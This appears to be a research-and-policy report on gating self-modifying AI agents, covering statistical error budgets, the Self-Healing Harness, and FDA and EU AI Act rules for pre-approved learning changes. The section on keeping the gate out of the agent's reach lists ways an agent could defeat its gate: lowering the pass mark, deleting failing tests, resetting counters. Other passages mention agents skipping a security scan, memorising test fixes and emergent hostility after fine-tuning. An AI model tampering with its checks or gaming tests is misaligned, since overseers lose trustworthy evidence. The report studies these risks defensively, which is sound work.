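Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, applied an error budget to coding agents. The language model's weights stay fixed, but the model proposes edits to its harness, such as a longer step limit, new strategy advice, or an earlier deadline for switching from reading code to changing it. The gate first tries each edit on a single task. If that goes well enough, it runs the old and new harnesses on the same batch of tasks with matched random seeds and calculates a lower bound on the gain. It then subtracts a correction for how much the edit shifts the scores, because an edited agent produces different data from the one it replaces.

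The allowance for the k-th confirmation attempt is

δ_k = δ₀ / (Z k log²(k+1))

where δ₀ is 0.05, log is the natural logarithm, and Z ≈ 3.39 makes the allowances add up to δ₀. The constant matters. Sengupta points out that putting 2 in its place, which looks like the obvious choice, would spend about 1.69 times the budget.

| Attempt | Allowance | Compared with the first | Paired trials for a 5-point margin |
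|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.07% | 1 | 2,800 |
| 10 | 0.026% | 1/120 | 6,600 |
| 100 | 0.0007% | 1/4,400 | 9,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.00003% | 1/99,000 | 12,000 |

The last column uses the fixed-size formula for L. The hundredth attempt has about 1/4,400 of the first attempt's allowance but needs only 3.4 times as many trials, because the number of trials grows with the logarithm of 1/δ_k. Sengupta's own bound, which permits repeated looks at the data, needs more trials than the fixed-size formula at every stage, and about 2.5 times as many at the hundredth attempt as at the first. An agent that submits one batch every two weeks reaches its hundredth attempt after nearly four years, while one that submits a candidate every five hours reaches it in three weeks.

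The gate accepts an edit if the corrected lower bound is at least −0.02, so it can accept an edit that makes the system slightly worse. Ten accepted edits that each lower the score by 2 points would lower it by 20 in total, and none would count as a mistake in the error budget. The operator needs a separate comparison with the reference version to catch this, as with an update cap measured from the previous version.

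### What Sengupta's experiments measured

Sengupta tested the system on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The system solved more tasks than a control with the learning algorithms switched off, 34 against 29 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 28 against 24 with GLM 5.2. But Sengupta left the gate for harness edits out of these tests because a round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with about 7 for everything else.

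Sengupta ran the gate alone with GPT-5.5, and it accepted no edits. That run therefore repeated the control, but the agent solved 36 tasks, compared with 29 the first time. Chance alone produced this seven-task gap, which is larger than the five-task gain credited to the full system. Sengupta acknowledges that each result is a single run.

The size of the test largely explains why the gate accepted nothing. With Sengupta's settings, even a comparison on all 52 tasks would leave a margin of about 48 points on the first attempt. An edit would have had to raise the average score by at least 46 points to pass. The experiment shows that a statistically careful gate can be useless on a small benchmark, but it does not show how well such a gate would tell good edits from bad ones with enough data.

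A less demanding check in the same system was more informative. About half of the code edits proposed in one kind of search failed to apply, apparently because the model had copied the plus and minus signs that mark changed lines. The system tested the obvious repair, stripping out the signs, on 34 recorded failures. It fixed none of them and was not adopted.

### What an error budget buys

Wu and colleagues' simulations show more clearly when a budget is worthwhile. In one, a program adjusted a setting of a numerical calculation 40 times per run. When it adopted any change that looked better on eight tasks, 76.5% of 2,000 runs adopted at least one change that was no improvement, and all of those runs adopted a harmful one. A proper confirmation test eliminated the observed errors and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. The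 plain 5% test did as well as the budget with slightly fewer comparisons. When the calculation had to be more precise, the eight-task check made no errors either.

A second set of simulations mixed helpful, useless and harmful changes. In 3.35% to 3.95% of runs, the 5% test adopted at least one change that was not an improvement. With the budget, the rate was 0.15% to 0.20%. The rate without a budget was far below the worst case calculated above, probably because many proposals were clearly good or bad and the betting test rarely used its full allowance. Nearly all the errors the budget prevented were useless changes, not harmful ones. In one setting, the agent adopted 5.03 helpful changes per run with the budget and 5.36 without it, and the budget required 20% more comparisons.

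The smaller allowance on later attempts makes small improvements especially hard to accept. With at most 512 comparisons, the chance of accepting a real 10-point gain was 28.7% at an allowance of 5% but 4.6% at the tenth attempt's allowance. Even an ideal test with the same number of comparisons could not have exceeded 14.6% at that smaller allowance.

If the test stays the same size, the agent eventually stops adopting changes. Suppose the evidence from one attempt can favour "better" over "no better" by at most a factor M. Then even an excellent candidate passes attempt k with probability at most Mα_k, so the expected number of adoptions over the agent's whole life is at most Mδ. An operator can avoid this by enlarging the test as attempts accumulate. Judging by the table, the increase can be gradual.

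### The Self-Healing Harness

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a gate that works while an agent is running. The gate tests each proposed change on a handful of past sessions, using fixed thresholds and no error budget. The agent's model doesn't change, and what it learns is stored as written rules.

1. Detection: after each turn, an evaluation service scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1. It raises an alarm if the score has not improved for ten turns while its best value is below 0.5, or if it falls more than 0.15 below its best. More expensive checks must then confirm that something went wrong before the session can serve as evidence.
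2. Proposal: the harness leaves a notice in an outside workspace. The agent reads it, examines the failed session and writes a rule to prevent a repeat.
3. Validation: the harness replays up to three past failures and up to two protected cases (sessions that scored well on some measures) with the new rule in force. The rule must raise the relevant score by at least 0.05 on one failure, and no score on any replayed case may fall by 0.05 or more.
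4. Promotion: a rule that passes becomes permanent, and the harness records the evidence for it. A rule that fails is retired. From time to time, the harness also tests all active rules together on stored cases.

When an environment can't replay a session, the harness uses the rule for the next three sessions and promotes it if the original failure becomes rarer. The rule then affects real work before anyone knows whether it is safe, and no protected case can reveal damage elsewhere. The harness rejected no rules in the four runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where replay was impossible.

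The evaluation compared agents with and without the harness in 16 paired runs, covering four models and three benchmarks. The agents proposed 2,306 rules and the harness promoted 1,244. Of 383 rules that failed on replay, 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but made a protected case worse. If the harness had checked only whether a rule fixed that failure, it would have kept all 211.

That number probably overstates the harm, because the harness compares each replay with the session's original score. It selects failures because they scored badly and protected measures because they scored well. When an unchanged agent repeats those sessions, chance alone will tend to raise the low scores and lower the high ones. A rule that did nothing could therefore appear to fix a failure and break something else. Replaying each case with and without the rule would separate the rule's effect from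 chance. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure whether a second replay would give the same verdict.

The average task score was higher with the harness in all 16 pairs, but the difference was larger than chance could easily explain in only two. In the largest comparison, on 166 tasks involving everyday apps, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The study didn't include a version that kept every rule without testing it, so the gains can't be attributed to the gate. Running the harness cost 1.72 times as much as running the agent alone and took 1.7 to 7 times as long.

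Rules that pass one at a time can still do harm together. In one run with GPT-5.6 Luna, the average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter of the tasks to 70 in the last, and the harness's advantage of 0.017 became a deficit of 0.016. The rules may have contradicted one another, or the added text may have distracted the model. The joint test missed the decline because it checked for a drop of 0.05 on a stored case, and the loss was small and spread over many tasks. An operator could test for this by regularly running the agent on ordinary tasks with all its rules and with none.

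### Keeping the gate outside the agent's reach

All these results depend on Tayebati and colleagues' stated assumption that the agent can write rules and read its workspace but can't edit the evaluator, the gate, the stored cases or the record of promotions. They also assume that the agent isn't trying to get around the gate. They offer no defence against an agent that manipulates the evaluator or stores what it has learned somewhere the harness doesn't check.

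Wu and colleagues' mathematical guarantee requires the same separation. It covers changes to the model, training procedure or task code, while the evaluator, test data and record of used allowances stay in a protected layer. Changing that layer needs separate justification, because a certificate issued under the old rule can't authorise a new rule. *Self-Harness* (2026), which lets a language model propose edits to its own harness, also keeps the evaluator and benchmark fixed.

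An agent with access to the right file could defeat the gate by lowering the pass mark, deleting a test it usually fails, or resetting the attempt counter. In Sengupta's schedule, resetting k from 100 to 1 would multiply the allowance by 4,400. Such changes could happen without any intent to cheat. An agent told to fix whatever is blocking its work might treat a failing test as the fault, and a routine restart could reset the counter. Wu and colleagues require the gate to record each attempt's allowance permanently before anyone sees the results. They also require it to identify exactly which candidate the results concern, because otherwise a different version could be installed under the same approval.

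The operator can enforce most of this with ordinary security measures. The gate should run under a separate account, on storage the agent cannot write to, and accept proposals only as data to test. The agent's other routes to lasting change, such as its memory store and scheduled tasks, have to go through the same gate or be closed, because an agent that can create a file and read it later can keep a rejected rule there.

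### How much learning a strict gate blocks

Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, argue that researchers should count the good updates a gate rejects as well as the bad ones it adopts, because a gate that rejects everything never adopts a bad update. They simulated a robot that learns to push ten objects, which differed in how easily they slid, to a target distance. Two objects were part of its initial training, and the other eight were introduced one at a time. Each update had to raise success on the new object by 5 points without lowering success on any protected object by more than 5.

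One gate calculated its margin from the range of possible results. Since X can be anywhere from −1 to 1, the margin was wide even when the two versions had behaved identically on every trial. With three comparisons, the gate needed 4,229 paired trials for each to confirm that an unchanged skill was unchanged. That is 25,374 runs in total, more than the largest test budget of 20,000.

The sharper gate looked at how often the two versions disagreed. If a candidate did worse than the current version on more than 5% of trials, the chance of seeing no such case in 117 trials would be

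0.95¹¹⁷ ≈ 0.25%

so 117 trials without a disagreement are enough. On an identical series of 256 proposed updates, the range-based gate accepted none at any budget. The sharper gate accepted 81 (31.6%) with 2,000 runs per stage and 229 with 20,000. With only 200 runs it too accepted nothing. Neither gate accepted an update that broke the rules.

Ma and Wu then let each gate's decisions shape what the robot learned next, with 2,000 runs per stage:

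| How updates were made and adopted | Share adopted | Final success | Average loss on earlier objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 0% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Trained on the new object only, always adopted | 100% | 28.1% | 79.9 points |
| Trained on old and new objects, always adopted | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Range-based gate | 0% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Sharper gate | 37.1% | 59.6% | 0 points |

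Always adopting updates gave both the best and the worst result, depending on the training method. Training on stored examples of old objects along with the new one (replay) prevented forgetting so well that there were no harmful updates for a gate to reject. Training on the new object alone left the robot worse off than if it had never learned. The sharper gate prevented that outcome, but it failed to adopt 60% of the good updates and finished 40 points behind replay.

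The simulation suited replay because each task was a single push, the robot always knew which object it was handling, and it could store every earlier example. An update to a language model may change thousands of behaviours, so there will be more disagreements and no complete set of examples to replay. Unlimited learning may also help real robots less than it helped the simulated one. Luo and colleagues report that extra data that robots collect on their own often bring only modest gains, which level off and can reverse. Ma and Wu's figures support improving the training method before relying on a gate, but they don't show that ungated learning is generally better.

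They also identify a weakness in always measuring from one fixed reference version. If success on an old task starts at 30%, rises to 90% and then falls to 26%, the gate permits the loss because 26% is within 5 points of the starting level. They therefore replace a task's reference whenever the tests confirm that an accepted update does at least as well on that task, so later versions have to stay close to the improved level. An operator could use the results of a full review to update each task's reference in the same way.

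### Adding values to the test

Every gate in these studies measures task success. Tayebati and colleagues state that theirs measures reliability, not broad alignment with human values, and Wu and colleagues warn that controlling errors can't repair a badly chosen objective. A rule such as "do not stop to ask for confirmation" may raise task completion without breaking any protected case, and the gate would then promote it and record the evidence in its favour. The release agents that learned to skip a security scan would also have passed, because they finished more releases.

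If the evaluation is biased, more data would make the gate more confident in the wrong answer. In a separate simulation, Ma and Wu selected the best of 256 candidates using a flawed model of how an object moves. The model overstated the winner's success rate by 40.8 points, and by 41.9 points when they drew new test cases from it for each candidate. User ratings that reward flattery, or an AI judge that overlooks it, would have a similar effect. The judges in the Self-Healing Harness were biased at first, marking agents down for using the harness's own tools, until the team changed the judges' instructions.

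An operator could treat values as protected skills. Besides testing for improvement, the gate would check that the candidate refuses harmful requests, asks for permission and admits failures about as often as the reference version. Rarer faults take more trials to rule out. By Ma and Wu's formula, 117 trials without a disagreement rule out a decline of 5 percentage points, but ruling out a decline of 0.1 points takes about 6,000. If an agent handles a million risky requests a month, a decline of 0.1 points could mean 1,000 more bad responses. The operator also needs a test for each value it wants to protect, and OpenAI had none for flattery when it released the April 2025 version of GPT-4o.

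### Tests that agents learn to pass

A gate that reuses the same tasks starts to select for passing those tasks. Suppose a test has 400 tasks and an agent's true success rate on such tasks is 50%. Its score will have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points from chance alone. If the agent tries 100 edits that do nothing useful and the operator keeps the one that scores highest, that edit will score about 56% on the test but only about 50% on new tasks.

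An agent that can read its test results may deliberately adapt to them. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises a critique by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, who concluded that most harness edits "memorize fixes rather than distilling strategies". For example, a rule that names the file containing one bug raises the score for that task but doesn't help with any others. Cursor runs the same risk if it tests thousands of candidates on its regression suites before revising the suites.

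An error budget does not prevent this, because it only limits the chance of mistaking luck for improvement on the population from which the gate draws its tests. Wu and colleagues drew new random samples from the same pool of 49,968 images at each attempt, so their guarantee holds for accuracy on that pool. A candidate that had memorised the pool would pass without any statistical error, because it really would be more accurate on those images. Wu and colleagues therefore kept separate images for training, for choosing a candidate and for confirming it, and used the final 12,804 only once, after making all decisions.

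Ma and Wu go further and require new trials for every decision, drawn after the candidate is final and never used again. Such trials are easy to generate with simulated robots, but a company would have to keep collecting new tasks and checking the answers. A year of fortnightly updates at 6,000 trials each would use 156,000 trials. *Self-Harness* is less strict. Its gate requires that performance hold up both on tasks the model learned from and on tasks it didn't. But if the gate uses the same held-out tasks every round, those tasks also influence which edits are kept.

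Another defence limits the change instead of the test. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* describes a gate from Columbia University that accepts a change only if the modified system clearly improves on validation data and its capacity, a measure of how complicated a pattern it can fit, stays under a cap. A system with little capacity can't memorise many answers, so a good score is more likely to reflect a general skill. The cap also excludes some useful changes.

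*You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) describes a system that improves robot controllers and promotes a new version at once if its gain is at least 1.5 times the margin of error. If the old version succeeds in 30 of 50 trials and the new one in 40 of 50, the gain is 20 percentage points, short of the 26 required. When the gain is too small, a second test runs both versions in the same situations. The rule does not limit the total chance of error across updates, so mistakes can accumulate over a long series. To guard against this, the developer can add a locked test whose results the system reads only when the whole process ends. An agent in service has no end point, so its operator would need a new locked test for each full review.

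## Medical device and EU rules that approve learning changes in advance

Wu and colleagues and the Self-Healing Harness set their own rules for accepting an update. In medicine and some other sensitive fields, the law sets part of those rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act both allow a developer to describe future changes before release, have that description reviewed once, and then make those changes without a new review each time.

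### What a device maker submits to the FDA

A company normally has to apply to the FDA again before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For software that retrains on new patient data, that could mean an application for every retraining. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device, so the maker can carry out the changes in the plan without applying again. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what the FDA expects, and the August 2025 edition keeps the same structure. The recommendations are not binding, but a maker that departs from its authorised plan risks seizure of the device or a court order.

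A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes that the maker can test.
- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test each candidate and release it, with pass marks fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, the effect of one change on another, and the effect of all of them together.

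The FDA recommends comparing each candidate version with both the original device and the last modified version, which would reveal slow drift as well as a sudden drop. If a candidate fails and the maker can trace the failure to something outside the plan, such as faulty test equipment, the maker may test the candidate again. Otherwise, the maker records the failure and does not install the update. The agency also asks makers that reuse test data how they will avoid fitting the model to it.

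Like Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues' certified boxes, an authorised plan covers versions that don't exist yet. But the plan relies on tests of each candidate, whereas a box comes with a proof that covers every version in it.

### Automatic and manual updates

A plan should specify whether the software will install changes automatically, which the FDA also calls continuous learning, or whether a person has to act, review or decide at some point. The agency will consider plans for automatic updates but regards them as more complex. It suggests that makers set clear limits on what such updates may do, and encourages them to discuss the design before applying. Updates may be yearly or continuous, and either the same for every device or different between hospitals or patients. If they differ, the plan should describe the local conditions that justify a change.

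When updates are automatic, only the tests in the plan can stop a faulty one. A person who reviews each candidate may notice a fault that no test measures, as some of OpenAI's testers did with GPT-4o, but needs the authority to stop the release. When the FDA issued the 2024 edition, Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the market were still "locked", meaning their algorithms did not change in use.

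### A patient monitor and a lung-disease test

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that watches the heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen of intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to reduce false alarms. Its plan allows retraining on more data, provided that the share of real emergencies the software detects (its sensitivity) stays within a set margin of the original device's. An update goes through these steps:

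1. The maker collects new patient data and retrains the model.
2. It tests the candidate by the methods in the protocol. The candidate must raise significantly fewer false alarms and stay within the margin on sensitivity.
3. It updates the label with the new performance figures and informs users.
4. It records the change in its own quality system and does not apply to the FDA.

The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is 2 percentage points. The maker compares each update with the original, so the pass mark stays at 88% however many updates follow.

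To show that sensitivity has stayed within the margin, the maker needs about 2,800 emergencies per version for an 80% chance of passing at 95% confidence. This assumes that the two versions are equally sensitive and that the maker tests them on separate sets of emergencies. Testing both on the same recordings would reduce that number, but a small maker may still spend longer collecting enough emergencies than waiting for a regulator's approval.

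In a variation on the example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The plan did not mention prediction or say how to test it, so the maker needs a new submission before it can sell the device for that purpose. This requirement can delay patients' access to a valuable new ability.

Fibresolve, a device that helps doctors diagnose a form of lung scarring, has changed under such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly clears). No patient's data appeared in both the training and test sets. Before release, the developers also compared the new version's results for subgroups with those of the previous version. Fibresolve doesn't learn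 while doctors use it. Its developers retrain it, test the new version and then lock it again, so updates come in batches and must pass tests before release.

### What falls outside a plan

A change under a plan must stay within the device's intended use. The FDA believes it could rarely judge in advance whether a device would remain safe for a new group of patients or a new condition. In its examples, software that analyses photographs of skin lesions for doctors may move to other smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard in the plan. A version that uses heat-sensing cameras or that patients use themselves needs a new submission.

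An update also falls outside the plan if the maker changes the test used to judge it. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for a particular group of patients, as planned, but has to use a different method of deciding which settings were right. The maker then needs a new submission. Changing the plan itself generally requires one too. These rules prevent a company from rewriting its own pass marks, as Wu and colleagues' protected layer does for an agent, because otherwise the tests would not hold back any update the company wanted to release.

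When a maker next applies to the FDA, the agency expects a summary of earlier changes made under a plan but does not intend to reassess whether they were adequate. Most devices reach the US market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already authorised. If the older device has a plan, the comparison must use the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under that plan, so companies cannot use those changes to lower the standard for later products.

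### How much time a plan saves

The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) application within 90 days, not counting time the maker spends answering questions. Suppose a maker closes a batch of data every 91 days and tests each candidate for 14 days. Without a plan approved in advance, new data take about 150 days on average to improve the device (45.5 for the batch to close, 14 for testing and 90 for review). An approved plan removes the 90-day review and cuts the average to about 60 days. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, warns that without well-designed plans, review could delay useful improvements for patients.

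The number of devices that could use plans is growing quickly. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* counts 1,614 US authorisations of AI-enabled devices up to June 2026, 977 of them after 2022. Those totals include devices without a plan, so they set only an upper limit on uptake. *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025), a conference report by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes worldwide adoption of plans as "burgeoning" but gives no count in its summary.

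### Systems that keep learning under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in recruitment, education and law enforcement, and AI in certain regulated products. Before release, the provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets requirements for areas such as risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the listed uses, the provider does this check itself. AI in these regulated products generally needs an outside assessor, called a notified body.

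Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43, a substantially modified system needs a new assessment even if its current user just keeps using it. Changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as a substantial modification if the provider fixed them in advance, assessed them and included them in the technical documentation.

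Learning that goes beyond those limits can still require a new assessment (Schnurr, 2026, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*). Under the EU's general product rules, though, a company doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change doesn't affect.

Article 15(4) also requires providers of learning systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into the system's later inputs. For example, a system that ranks job applicants and learns from who gets hired gets no data on how the people it ranked low would have performed, so its early mistakes can become permanent.

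Planned learning is hard to distinguish from substantial modification. Schnurr describes a retailer with a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to decide internal promotions, adds attendance records and has it analyse videos, that is probably a substantial modification. Retraining it regularly on the last twelve months of applications is harder to classify, because results may shift between demographic groups. Lowering the cut-off for the shortlist, which changes no code, is also hard to classify.

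Such cases depend largely on the first assessment, so providers have a reason to describe future changes broadly. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines. Schnurr suggests that the guidelines list changes that do and do not qualify, as EU guidance on medical software already does. Schnurr also suggests that they treat revised instructions, new tools and weaker safeguards as possible triggers, along with retraining.

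These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

### When someone modifies a general-purpose model

Models such as those behind ChatGPT come under separate rules, which have applied since August 2025. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat further training by the original developer as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer must keep its technical documentation up to date. If the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also keep evaluating and reducing that risk. The developer does not need outside approval before releasing an update.

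Under the Commission's indicative test, another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties for the modification if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. A company can apply this test before it starts. But computing power is a poor guide to changes in a model's values. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o hostile on unrelated subjects by fine-tuning it on 6,000 coding examples, which must have taken a tiny fraction of the computing power used to train the original model.

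A system's purpose can bring it under the high-risk rules even if nobody retrains the model. For example, a company that builds a job-applicant filter on top of a general-purpose system becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr finds the outcome less clear when personnel staff use a general assistant to summarise and compare CVs, or when an agent takes up a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it.

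### The two gates side by side

| | FDA change control plan | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| What the advance review covers | Listed changes, with tests and pass marks for each | The system, including changes the provider fixed in advance |
| Who carries it out | The FDA | The provider for most listed uses, a notified body for many products |
| Who checks each planned update | The maker | The provider |
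| Wait for a planned update | The maker's own testing | The provider's own testing |
| What an unplanned change requires | A new submission, if the change is significant | A new assessment, if the change is a substantial modification |

Both systems approve a range of changes and leave the individual updates to the company. An important advantage of the FDA's version is that someone outside the company judges the tests before the company relies on them. Gong and colleagues recommend this kind of independent authorisation for AI agents. A European company that ranks job applicants can itself define the permitted changes, assess them and decide whether an update falls within them. An authority may later disagree, but the system will already have been ranking applicants.

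Both also review one system at a time. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one supplier's software estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and a second supplier's alarm system uses that estimate to set how closely it monitors the patient afterwards. The first supplier recalibrates its model under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives estimates unlike those its supplier tested it on, and it may detect fewer emergencies even though it has not changed. The FDA asks makers whether an updated device needs testing with the equipment around it, which would help if the maker knows what that equipment is.

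### Whether advance approval can cover values

These rules work best for a system with one job and an agreed measure of success. The maker of a lung-disease test, for example, can promise to keep its sensitivity and specificity above a given level. A general-purpose assistant has no such short list of measures. Schnurr notes that general-purpose systems usually also lack an initial assessment for a stated purpose, with which a later version could be compared. Wilf-Townsend adds that use might bring back biases or other behaviour that the developer had removed, without the model gaining any new ability.

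The patient monitor's plan already protects something like a value. The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to sound fewer alarms of every kind, and the margin on sensitivity prevents retraining from shifting the device's priorities that way. A plan for a coding agent could set similar margins on how often the agent refuses to write malware and how often it asks before deleting files. The EU's requirements also cover more than accuracy, such as bias and human oversight.

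That approach protects only the values that someone thought to list. A device maker can base its list on the device's intended use, which changes under a plan may not alter. The developer of a general-purpose agent would have to anticipate effects far from the subject of the training. A description of modifications that said "retrain on coding examples" would have been accurate for Betley and colleagues' experiment, but it would have given a reviewer no reason to test the model's views on enslaving humans.

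Plans also depend on the company controlling every copy. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of an insurance agent whose daily use gradually teaches a specialised model to discriminate illegally. The agent can't test for this change, and the original developer, who could, may never see that copy. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure on regulators either to examine individual copies, which would reduce users' privacy somewhat, or to control how developers allow their models to change. The second option would amount to requiring a change control plan for general-purpose models. That requirement would be hard to enforce once people can run a model on their own computers and let it learn there.
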